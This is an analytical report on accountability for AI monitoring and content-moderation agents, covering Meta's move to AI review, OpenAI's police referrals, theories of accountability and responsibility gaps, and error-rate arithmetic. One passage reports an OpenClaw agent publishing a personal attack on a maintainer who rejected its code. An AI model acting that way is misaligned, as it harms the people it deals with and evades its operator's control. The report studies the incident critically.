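# Accountability for Autonomous AI Agents in Monitoring and Content Moderation

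## What monitoring and moderation agents do, and what accountability means

A monitoring agent is an AI system that examines content, transactions or behaviour, decides whether something is wrong and acts on that decision without a person approving each case. Social media platforms use such agents to take down posts and suspend accounts, researchers have built them to investigate payments, and AI companies scan their users' conversations for signs of planned violence. Moderators, compliance officers and fraud investigators have done this work for decades, and when one of them got a case badly wrong, there was usually an identifiable employee whom a customer or judge could ask why. Accountability for monitoring agents concerns who has to answer for a machine's decision, to whom, and what happens if their answer is inadequate.

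### From filter to agent

A filter only gives each item, such as a comment or an uploaded picture, a score for how likely it is to break a rule. A person picks the threshold above which something happens. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses such automated tools to detect harmful prompts, uploads and replies, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Filters typically learn from thousands of hand-labelled examples. As a result, they usually catch a particular insult but miss sarcasm or a coded phrase with no offensive word in it, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can work from the written policy itself, take into account what the poster probably meant and produce an explanation.

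That moves the interpretation of the rule into the machine. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), which studies moderation at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, points out that real policies contain severity levels and exception clauses. A platform can put these in a language model's prompt and change its rules without building a new training set. However, *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions about unchanged content. A platform that rewrites a paragraph for clarity may therefore unintentionally remove different posts.

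An agent does more than read one item and give a verdict, because it also chooses what to look at next. *AMLBench* (2026) includes an agent that traces suspect funds across blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency transfers. It works in rounds:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(g, D, H_{t-1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the decision in round $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, $g$ is written guidance on tracing funds, $D$ describes the available queries, and $H_{t-1}$ is the history of what the agent has done and found so far. The software runs the chosen query, adds the result to the history, and the model chooses again. The investigation ends when the model requests no more queries and submits a valid result. Because each choice depends on the history, one early query can change the rest of the investigation. A filter's score can be explained from the item and the filter, but explaining this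 agent's finding requires the sequence of queries and results that led to it.

The boundary between filters and agents is not sharp. A filter connected to an automatic delete rule is a crude monitoring agent, because the combination decides and acts without human approval. Many systems also use both. Large language models are too slow and expensive to check every post, so, as Kath and colleagues explain, small, fast models check most posts and the language model handles the ambiguous ones. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) separates passive tools, which carry out strictly defined tasks, from agentic systems, which pursue open-ended goals with little human intervention. For accountability, the more useful test is probably whether a person approved the particular decision before it took effect.

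### One case in three settings

Cases go through roughly the same steps in every setting. An item comes in, the system judges it against a rule, an action follows, and sometimes a report goes to another body.

When a moderation system judges that a photo posted on Instagram breaks the ban on child sexual abuse material, the platform removes the post and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects such reports. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta's apps sent the center over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation in the last quarter of 2025. More than 2 million of those concerned shared or re-shared images and videos. A mistaken judgement about a photo can therefore lead to suspicion of a serious crime.

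Suppose a bank customer wires a large sum to an unfamiliar account abroad. The rule comes from the bank's anti-money-laundering procedures, the agent judges that the pattern looks like laundering, and the bank holds the payment. The bank then files a suspicious activity report, which *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes as the formal way financial institutions escalate such suspicions to regulators. An average report takes about two hours of work and a complex one up to 21, according to *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025), which helps explain the interest in automation. That paper's prototype covers the whole process, from taking on a customer through monitoring and investigation to the report. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) automates less of the work, with agents drafting the report and human investigators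 reviewing and refining it.

The stakes are highest when an agent flags a person as a possible threat. For example, when a ChatGPT user writes about hurting someone, an automated system can flag the conversation. Trained staff then read it in context because automated systems may detect a signal but miss intent or nuance, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. The staff can dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not specified a target, means and time. It made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

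To show that referrals do some good, OpenAI linked to a news report about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in detention before his release on 13 August. Those dates put his arrest in June, before the quarter OpenAI was counting. He denies guilt through his lawyer.

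Under this policy, a person reviews what the monitoring agent flags and decides whether to refer someone to the police. But the agent determines which conversations that person reads, so a threat it doesn't flag may never reach a reviewer.

### Meta's shift to AI review

Meta is the main present-day example of a company handing the judgement step to language models. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), Meta for years used older AI to detect spam and abuse at scale and paid moderators from contractors such as Accenture to review posts by hand. In March 2026, Meta promised in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) to deploy more advanced systems "over the next few years", each only after it had consistently beaten existing methods, and to rely less on outside vendors. AI would take on repetitive reviews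 of graphic content and areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing tactics. People would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

Meta moved faster than "the next few years" suggests. By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and the company was aiming for 90% or more automation in some violation categories by the end of 2026. Both figures come from the Financial Times, as cited in Fortune's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, stretches the goal to virtually all decisions about posts and ads, whereas heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) limits it, as Wallace does, to certain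 types of content. The figure of one half appears to cover only work that would otherwise have gone to a person, which would leave out whatever older software already removed on its own. Meta says that the models make fewer errors than its reviewers, while some employees think the rollout is too fast.

Both decisions that Meta named in March come late in a case, and neither covers the original suspension. An account can therefore be suspended with no human involved, and a person may become involved only if the owner appeals. On 27 October, a week before the US midterm elections, Meta suspended an Instagram page aimed at Latino voters that belonged to Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Florida. Her campaign was posting from a rally at the time. The page was back early the next morning, as Carbonaro reported in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during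 key rally* (2026). Meta attributed the suspension to an error in its systems, according to Wallace.

### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People use the word for nearly anything they like in an institution, and Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to show whether a given official or agency was accountable at all. Bovens, a scholar of public administration, was writing about the European Union, but AI researchers, including Nguyen and colleagues, have adopted his definition.

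Under this definition, the actor must give its account to a particular forum, so publishing information to the world at large is only transparency, which may help a forum but cannot replace one. Whether accountability also requires consequences is more contested. Some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens argues that without a possible sanction the actor is merely providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot impose penalties but still get people redress. The safety report that OpenAI has promised every six months from early 2027 is transparency by this definition, because the company will choose what goes into it and the promise gives no particular body the right to question the contents.

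*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) adds updating the AI system as a final step, since the point of holding anyone to account is to improve their later conduct. This step seems right for monitoring agents, because without it a platform could explain a wrongful suspension, accept the verdict and pay a fine while the same model kept making the same mistake.

Two disputes from October 2026, both in Wallace's article, show how much the forum matters. In Brazil, the forum was the Superior Electoral Court, which could demand an account from Meta, reject it and back its orders with fines. The campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained to the court that Meta was restricting his reach in favour of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The court ordered equal treatment under threat of a daily fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000), found Meta's first response insufficient and gave the company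 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. Meta denied unequal treatment, blamed technical errors and listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' ad accounts. Prosecutors replied that the errors had varied by candidate, which was hard to reconcile with the technical explanation.

No Kings, a US protest coalition, had no such forum. Meta suspended its Instagram account for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. A Meta vice president first attributed the suspension to unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. A day later, the vice president attributed it to a tool that had been reading profiles and posts and was built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Bovens would accept that journalists can act as a forum and that bad publicity is a consequence, so there was some accountability.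 But nobody involved could make Meta choose between its explanations or back either of them up.

Three related ideas are easy to confuse with accountability. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Answerability is the duty and ability to give reasons for a decision and respond to challenges. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats giving reasons as the first step of the accountability relationship.

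Suppose a bank's agent stops a tenant's rent payment because the landlord shares a name with someone on a sanctions list, and the tenant loses the flat. The bank tested the agent properly and nobody there was careless, so perhaps nobody deserves blame, though it is disputed whether AI creates a real "responsibility gap" of this kind. If the contract requires the bank to compensate the tenant for any wrongly stopped payment, the bank is still liable, and it can pay without explaining why the agent acted. Suppose instead that the contract excludes compensation, but a clerk explains the reasons to the tenant and replies to every objection. The bank has then answered the tenant, but it becomes accountable only when an ombudsman or a court can judge those reasons and impose consequences.

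### The parties and the questions between them

The developer builds and trains the model, and the deployer puts the agent into use. Heise online reports that Meta used Google's Gemini for moderation before telling employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. When Meta used Gemini, two companies were behind the removal of a user's post, Google as developer and Meta as deployer. With Muse Spark, Meta is both, so it has no outside developer to blame.

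An affected person is anyone the agent acts against or fails to protect. In the Brazilian police case, this is the farmer, and it would also have been his son if the threat had been real and the system had missed it. A rule that flags more readily gives the son more protection, but it also flags more people in the farmer's position who meant nothing by what they wrote.

The forum may be a court, a regulator, an appeal body or the affected person. Meta also has the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions and was due in 2026 to examine, for the first time, its approach to disabling accounts. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded to the March announcement by insisting on independent oversight whether people or AI moderate content. But the Board has limited influence over general policy.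 Of the 326 recommendations Meta had answered by the end of 2025, it had committed to implementing, or exploring whether it could implement, only 80%.

Any working accountability scheme has to settle what standard the agent is judged by, what record is used, who judges it and what consequences follow. All four were unsettled in autumn 2026. Instagram's notice to Nixon cited its standards on "account integrity", but she still had to ask publicly for an explanation. The farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Nixon could appeal to Meta until 25 April 2027, nearly six months after the election. Lula won his runoff on 25 October, and by 3 November the electoral court had not yet decided whether to fine the company.

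## Can an AI agent itself answer for its decisions?

When Instagram suspended the accounts of Angie Nixon and No Kings, Meta gave the explanations. But a language model can write explanations too, so a platform could let the agent that made a decision defend it. Suppose a moderation agent closes the account of a woman who sells second-hand phones. It read her posts and concluded from her unusually low prices that she was running a scam. Her prices are actually low because she buys phones with cracked screens and repairs them. She has lost most of her customers and wants an explanation.

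To be accountable itself, the agent would have to manage every step, from explaining the closure to changing its conduct afterwards. According to Kun, people too often cannot question today's AI or discuss anything with it, let alone sanction it. Better engineering could fix the obstacles that come from how companies have built their systems, but others would remain.

### What an agent can do

Supplying information is the easiest step. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes what a software agent would need to do to take part in accountability itself. Before starting a task, it would plan for later questions, for instance by choosing a method that experts recognise as good practice. While working, it would keep a "trace" that records, for each decision, the relevant facts, the options it considered, the one it took and why, and the result. Afterwards it would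 choose what to report, answer follow-up questions and accept the forum's judgement and any remedy.

For the phone seller, the trace would include the posts, the price comparison and any milder options, such as a warning. Saving all this is easy, but deciding what is relevant is harder, because the agent and the forum may disagree and because a trace can expose other people. The seller's trace might contain complaints from buyers who do not want her to read them. Cranefield and Oren suspect that there is often no provably correct choice and that organisations may have to set rules. That seems right for monitoring agents, since an agent that decides what to keep also selects the evidence about its own conduct. The same problem arises when the agent reports, because a complete trace is too much for most people to read and a summary lets the agent choose what to leave out.

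Whether an AI agent can give reasons for its decisions is more contentious. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that a machine can at best supply the causal history of what it did, because it is incapable of moral reasoning and justification. "Her prices were 60% below average" is causal history, whereas a justification would have to explain why low prices are enough evidence to close an account without asking the owner first. Today's language models can also write such a justification, citing the policy, but it may not match the processing behind the decision.

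No one is bound by the reason an agent gives for a decision. When an employee gives a reason, a supervisor can ask about it later and the next customer can demand the same treatment. An agent can give one phone seller a reason and the next seller the opposite reason without having to explain the inconsistency. Its reasons therefore count as an answer only if the platform adopts them as its own.

Agents are better at responding to challenges than this might suggest. The seller can send her repair receipts, and the agent can read them and reopen the account within seconds if the platform lets it. Cranefield and Oren want agents to handle "what if" questions as well as "why" questions. For example, to find out whether the account would have stayed open if the prices had been normal, the platform can run the case again with different prices instead of relying on the agent's opinion. This kind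 of discussion is often missing from AI accountability schemes. Kun describes a seven-stage model of AI audits, based on 435 audit tools, that has no explicit stage for debate or for updating the system.

People can easily overestimate an agent's ability to change its conduct. Nguyen and colleagues examined an incident involving OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents on personal computers. An OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and published a personal attack on the maintainer who rejected it. The agent later posted an apology and immediately went on submitting code to other projects. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as a sign that it could not learn from consequences. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the offence was the attack, not submitting code. A better test would be how the agent treated the next maintainer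 who rejected its work.

Still, an apology does not change the model that produced it. OpenClaw agents can edit the file that describes their own character, and a moderation agent with a similar power could accept the phone seller's correction and stop treating low prices as suspicious. But scammers would then have a reason to argue with it too. A sensible platform would reserve that power for its staff, so the agent cannot promise the seller that it will do better next time.

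Kun agrees with Bovens that accountability also needs a sanction, because the threat of one makes an actor answer questions and accept a judgement. An AI agent replies without any threat whenever its deployer has set it up to reply. The threat is needed for the deployer, which can switch the agent's explanations off.

### An agent as a witness

Cranefield and Oren illustrate their proposal with a fictional earthquake in which a human operator oversees robots delivering supplies. One delivery arrives hours late, and wounded people get worse. The operator asks the robot why it did not take the direct route, and it replies that a rescue robot was in the way. The operator then asks why it did not request a new aerial map, which would have shown the obstacle that delayed it. The robot cites a rule that allows such a request only when the existing map is at least a day old, and its map was two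 hours old. The operator shortens the limit to one hour for all robots and sends a drone with the supplies.

The operator also postpones maintenance so that the mapping drones can fly more often. A few days later several of them stop working, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician.

This is a research agenda, not a report on a working system, but it shows what an agent that can explain its decisions well would be useful for. The robot's answers help the operator find a bad rule, which the operator has the authority to change. Only the human operator is found at fault, and nobody punishes the robot. If the phone seller's agent said that it closes any account with prices 60% below average, it would help in the same way, by revealing a rule that someone at the platform wrote or failed to notice.

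Kun describes a real case closer to monitoring, in which an ethics board oversaw the development of a video surveillance system. The board put its questions to the project team, which worked on them between meetings and carried some into later projects. Under Kun's definition, the forum puts its questions about the AI to "a responsible party". The agent can help that party answer but doesn't replace it.

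### The responsibility-gap argument

All this assumes that there is a responsible party. The best-known argument that there may not be one dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, considered machines that learn. Sparrow, a philosopher, applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. Together their arguments run as follows:

1. Nobody is justly responsible for an outcome unless they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
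2. No human has that knowledge and control over a particular decision by an autonomous, learning machine.
3. The machine is not a fit bearer of responsibility either.
4. So nobody is responsible for the decision.

Matthias starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. If a machine works as described in its manual, the operator answers for what it does, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer does. This is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what to expect. But a lift that learns from the traffic in its building may leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and no manual could have predicted that. By then, the lift was following a rule that the manufacturer did not write and the operator did not know.

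In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. He argues that the programmers are not responsible, because they could neither predict nor control what an autonomous system would choose, and that the commander is not responsible, because the machine really chose its own target. He holds that the machine is not responsible either, because nobody can punish it. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this the classic statement of the argument.

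Matthias and Sparrow draw different conclusions. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so using autonomous weapons would be wrong. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and will have to change its moral practice and laws.

### Testing the argument on the closed account

The first premise is plausible for blame, since it would be unfair to blame an engineer for something she could neither foresee nor prevent. But Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and the premise is much weaker for liability, which does not always require fault, as with the stopped rent payment. It is also weaker for answerability, because the platform can explain to the phone seller why it uses the agent and what went wrong, even if nobody there could have predicted her case.

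The second premise depends on what the human is supposed to control. Matthias was thinking mainly of machines that keep learning while in use. A platform can instead install a fixed version of a model and test it on old cases. Nobody could predict that this seller would lose her account, but the platform could estimate how many honest sellers would lose theirs. Matthias considers this reply in a footnote and dismisses it, because a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors.

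That conclusion is too hasty, as one of Matthias's own examples shows. He describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its builders made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, and he concludes that the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms if the system's limits were clear beforehand. But accepting more false alarms was the builders' decision. The phone seller's platform made several decisions of this kind, all fully under its control: how much suspicion is enough, whether closure or a warning follows, and whether anyone checks first.

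Some philosophers make the same reply about weapons. A commander who sends out an autonomous drone cannot choose which target it will strike, but can choose whether to launch it, and so controls the risk. Being responsible for a risk is probably close enough to being responsible for the resulting harm if people want an explanation or compensation. Whether the commander is to blame depends on whether the risk was a reasonable one to take.

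Sparrow concedes much of this. He writes that if autonomy meant only that a weapon was sometimes unpredictable, using it would be like firing long-range artillery, and the commander would remain responsible for shells that landed in the wrong place. His argument requires a machine that acts on ends of its own, and the reasons he imagines for the bombing include revenge for destroyed robot comrades. The moderation agent that misread the phone seller's price list had no such ends. It was applying the platform's policy badly, so by Sparrow's own standard, responsibility remains with those who deployed it.

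Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make choices their commanders do not control, yet are too young to bear full responsibility for them. But most people would condemn the adult who armed the children, and would do so more strongly because the children were hard to control. Similarly, a person who chooses to rely on an unpredictable system can be more to blame because it is unpredictable.

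Sparrow supports the third premise by arguing that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that punishment requires suffering. He imagines docking a robot's wages, restraining it or destroying it, and doubts that it would suffer in a way that anyone found morally compelling. If it did, it would be a moral person, and people would owe it the same concern as human soldiers. Sparrow leaves that possibility open but does not expect it. The premise seems safe for present agents, but his reasoning would also imply that companies cannot be held responsible. Companies do not suffer either, yet courts fine them because the people who run them mind losing money.

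So the conclusion holds for a small group of cases at most. If the platform tested its agent properly, set sensible thresholds, offered a quick appeal and still closed the seller's account, perhaps nobody is to blame. The same is true when a careful human moderator makes an honest mistake. Matthias himself mentions a technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, where society blames nobody and shares the cost. The phone seller could accept that if someone restored her account and paid for her losses.

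### Is a gap bad, if there is one?

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts writers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept that they exist without much concern, and those who worry about them. Tigard, who wrote *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), is in the first group.

Danaher has a different worry. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* lists him among the writers who have discussed the objection that a robot's wrongdoing would leave nobody to punish. People who have been wronged often want a culprit even when none exists, and compensation doesn't satisfy that wish. A platform under pressure may then blame someone convenient, such as the last employee to adjust the agent's settings, and the affected person gets an apology from someone who could not have prevented the closure.

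Yet Danaher has also defended some responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that some choices are tragic whichever way they go, and that handing them to a machine can spare people part of the burden, but only if they accept that a gap may follow. Deciding whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police could be such a choice, since a mistaken report puts an innocent man in a cell, while a child may die if a real threat goes unreported. But handing over the decision relieves only the person who would otherwise have made it. The man wrongly jailed still needs someone he can question about it.

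### Systems built so that nobody answers

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen and colleagues go further than Matthias and argue that certain combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They identified 20 conditions that produce this result, drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Some concern the machine, such as decisions that nobody can trace or that come too fast for anyone to supervise. Others concern the organisation, such as a person formally in charge who has no power to intervene.

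They found 17 of the 20 in OpenClaw. Hundreds of people had contributed to the software, and its licence disclaimed all liability. The agent in the matplotlib incident had a human-sounding name, a blog and a social media account, but its operator could not be identified for over a week. People who wanted to blame someone could see only the agent. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with it.

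The researchers assessed this one extreme case from three public sources, and they acknowledge that choosing such an autonomous system may have raised the count. The phrase "regardless of effort" applies only while the current arrangement stays in place, and they regard most of the 20 conditions as fixable through clearer roles, new rules or different incentives. A requirement to register agents, for example, would have made the OpenClaw operator easier to find. The phone seller doesn't have that problem, because she knows which platform closed her account.

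In their view, one condition cannot be fixed: an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse. Where accountability depends on that, they think the law can only hold humans liable regardless of fault or restrict the use of such systems.

### Retraining, withdrawal and a posted stake

Even if nobody can punish an agent, a forum can order its deployer to change it or switch it off. Cranefield and Oren borrow four remedies from research on public services, which are putting the error right, sanctioning those responsible, paying compensation and guaranteeing that the error will not happen again. Retraining is a remedy of the last kind. It might protect the next person who repairs phones, but it does nothing for the seller who has already lost her customers. As Medsker and Virmani (2026) say in *The accountability vacuum*, nobody can simply take back a wrong output from an agent in live use.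 Retraining can also move the harm to other affected persons. An agent that has learned to trust low prices will let more real scams through, and people will lose money to them.

Withdrawing the agent stops its errors and costs the deployer money, so it is more like a sanction. But the penalty falls on the company, because the software has no preference about being switched off. The company can also easily evade the penalty by bringing back the same model under another name with slightly different instructions. Whether users benefit depends on what replaces the agent, and a cheaper filter might close more honest users' accounts.

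A more ambitious idea is to give the agent something to lose. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) observes that nobody can shame or imprison an agent, or meaningfully fine it. Xu would give each agent a cryptographic identity and a blockchain wallet. When one agent hired another, software called a smart contract would hold the payment until it had verified proof that the work was complete. Because new agents own nothing, they would stake their reputation, a public score based on past performance, and bad conduct would leave a permanent mark on it.

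In moderation, a stake could work like a deposit. The agent would put up money for each account it closed, and an owner who won an appeal would receive it automatically. For the phone seller, this would be quicker than any lawsuit. If the agent staked only its reputation, she would receive nothing. Someone would still have to judge the appeal, because software can check that a computation is complete but not whether an account deserved to be closed. An agent with a ruined score might also start again under a new identity, since Xu's scheme lets anyone create one without permission.

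Xu imagines agents that earn their own money, but a moderation agent works for a platform, so the platform would fund the deposit. The scheme could still be useful, although the bond would be the platform's, even if it were in the agent's name. It would also need a matching penalty for missed dangers, because otherwise the cheapest policy would be to close no accounts.

### Legal personhood

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that under current US law an AI system is property and nobody can sue it. Idaho and Utah have also ruled out AI personhood by statute. However, Nguyen and colleagues cite two legal writers, Banteka and Turner, for proposals to place legal liability directly on AI systems.

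There are precedents for treating a non-human as a party to a lawsuit. A corporation can own property, make contracts and pay damages, although lawyers still argue about whether fines adequately punish an entity that can't be imprisoned. Roman law took another approach, which Mukherjee and Chang also describe. A slave was not a legal person but could do business with a fund called the *peculium*. The master owed the whole debt if the slave had acted on the master's direct orders, but no more than the fund was worth if the deal was merely part of running the fund.

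The main advantage of personhood for the phone seller is that she could sue the agent without working out whether the fault lay with the developer, the deployer or an employee of either. But she could recover only what the agent owned, and the platform would decide how much that was. The Roman cap was perhaps tolerable for merchants who had chosen to trade with a slave, but she never chose to deal with the agent, and a poorly funded one would protect the platform from her claim. Personhood would not have helped much in the OpenClaw case either, because an operator who wanted to stay hidden would have been unlikely to register the agent and give it money.

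Mukherjee and Chang reject personhood for AI agents and would use an agent's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. A court would treat the agent's goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for reasonable care. It would then examine how developers, deployers and users each contributed to the result. In the phone seller's case, it might find that the platform had rewarded the agent for closing suspicious accounts quickly and had built in no check before a permanent closure.

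The weak point is foresight, because a program may calculate something that no one knew. If the agent had estimated a 30% chance that the seller was honest and closed her account anyway, that would count against the platform only if someone there had chosen the rule that allowed the closure, or should have noticed it.

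## How often agents err, and what error rate they should be held to

A platform can estimate how many honest sellers its agent will shut out, so others can argue about whether that number is too high.

### Why most flags can be wrong

An agent makes two kinds of error. A false positive, or wrong flag, is a harmless post, person or transaction that the agent flags. A false negative, or missed danger, is a harmful one that it lets pass. If $TP$ is the number of right flags, $FP$ the number of wrong flags, $FN$ the number of missed dangers and $TN$ the number of harmless items that the agent leaves alone, then:

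$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the agent flags. The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of violations that it catches. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, the measure that matters to someone who has been flagged.

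Suppose users write 100 million posts, of which 0.5% break the rules. An agent detects 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless posts. It therefore catches 450,000 of the 500,000 violations and misses 50,000, but it also flags 497,500 of the 99.5 million harmless posts. Its precision is 450,000 out of 947,500 flags, or 47%, so a user whose post is flagged has probably not broken the rules.

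This happens because only a small share of posts are violations (a low base rate). If half the posts were violations, more than 99% of the same agent's flags would be right. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. The researchers gave four AI models Bluesky's policy and compared the models' decisions with labels the researchers had assigned. Among posts that Bluesky had already flagged, 84% of which were violations, 87% or 88% of the models' flags were right. Among 1,000 random posts, 2.7% of which were violations, only 31% to 55% of the flags were right. A vendor that tests its product mostly on violating posts can therefore truthfully advertise a much higher precision than customers will get when they use it to screen all posts.

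Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even less informative. The agent in the example is 99.45% accurate, while an agent that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate. Platforms still report accuracy under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that governs how they moderate content, explain decisions and handle complaints. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported 100% accuracy and a detection rate of 52%. YouTube reported almost 99% accuracy for users' content and a detection rate of 0.15%, which is so low that it may reflect YouTube's method of calculation more than its moderation.

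### Moving the threshold

A platform can adjust how readily an agent flags posts. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same 100 million posts.

| Suspicion needed to flag | Detection rate | False positive rate | Wrong flags | Missed dangers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 99,500 | 150,000 | 78% |
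| Medium | 90% | 0.5% | 497,500 | 50,000 | 47% |
| Low | 95% | 1% | 995,000 | 25,000 | 32% |

Lowering the flagging threshold from medium to low catches 25,000 more violations but adds 497,500 wrong flags, or about 20 for each extra violation. That would be far too many for spam, but it might be reasonable for threats to kill a child if the only consequence of a flag were that a trained person read the conversation.

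If $p$ is the probability that an item is harmful, $W$ the harm done by a wrong flag and $M$ the harm done by a missed danger, flagging does less expected harm than not flagging when

$$p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

The agent that closed the phone seller's account put the chance of a scam at 70%. Closing it was right only if a wrong closure is less than about 2.3 times (70/30) as bad as a missed scam. Whoever set the threshold for closing accounts applied such a ratio, though perhaps nobody at the platform thought about it. The calculation assumes that about 70% of the accounts the agent scores at 70% are scams, which is why *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for AI moderators, tests their confidence as well as their verdicts.

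Wrong flags harm people like the phone seller, while missed dangers harm the victims of scams or violence. The platform bears little of either harm, so it is tempted to reduce whichever kind of error is drawing complaints. In early 2025, Meta limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations. Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, and Meta said it was making far fewer mistakes. Some of the changes behind that improvement also exposed people to more violence and harassment.

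For some content, no flagging threshold works well. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) examines 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, each labeled by three trained native speakers. Only 0.29% were hateful. Every automated system tested either flagged large numbers of harmless tweets or missed much of the hate. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, caught most of the hateful tweets only at very low precision, though newer models may do better.

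The systems were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. If a platform deleted every tweet in that group, roughly one in 20 deletions would be correct. Having people read those tweets would still be a good use of their time, and Tonneau and colleagues recommend doing that instead.

### Meta's 13% and 10%

Meta's main argument for replacing reviewers is that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and find 10% more actual violations. A spokesman gave these figures in July (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI is deleting accounts*), and the company repeated them in November in a statement to the Guardian (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the figures are averages from tests Meta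 has run since March.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the company's general method, which is to compare a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Meta therefore probably used those reviewers' decisions as the correct answers when it scored both the models and ordinary reviewers. "Mistakes" probably means wrong removals, since Meta counts the extra violations separately.

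Meta has not said how many posts it tested, in which languages or under which policies, or whether it counts wrongly deleting a holiday photo the same as wrongly closing a business account. Most importantly, it has not said how often the human reviewers were wrong. If the reviewers made 10 mistakes in every 100 removals, the models would make 8.7, but if the reviewers made 2, the models would make 1.7.

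Error rates can also differ widely between the categories in an average. In March, Meta said that an early system for adult sexual solicitation had made over 60% fewer mistakes than its review teams. If that category is part of the 13% average, the models must have improved much less on others, and may have done worse than people on some. Employees told the Guardian that the systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English.

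Even if the 13% is right, the total number of mistakes can rise. The total is the error rate multiplied by the number of decisions, so it stays the same when

$$0.87 \times \frac{\text{new number of decisions}}{\text{old number of decisions}} = 1$$

If the number of decisions grows by more than about 14.9%, Meta will make more mistakes than before, and if it doubles, Meta will make 74% more. Removing the extra violations that the model finds uses up part of that margin. If 10% of the reviewers' removals were wrong, a model that found 10% more violations would make about 8% more removals on the same posts.

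Growth well beyond 15% is quite likely, because a model can check posts that reviewers never had time for. Meta says that its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and that one of them stops 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Decisions like these prevent harm, so a higher total of mistakes isn't enough to condemn the change. But users whose languages Meta didn't previously cover now face a new risk of wrongful suspension.

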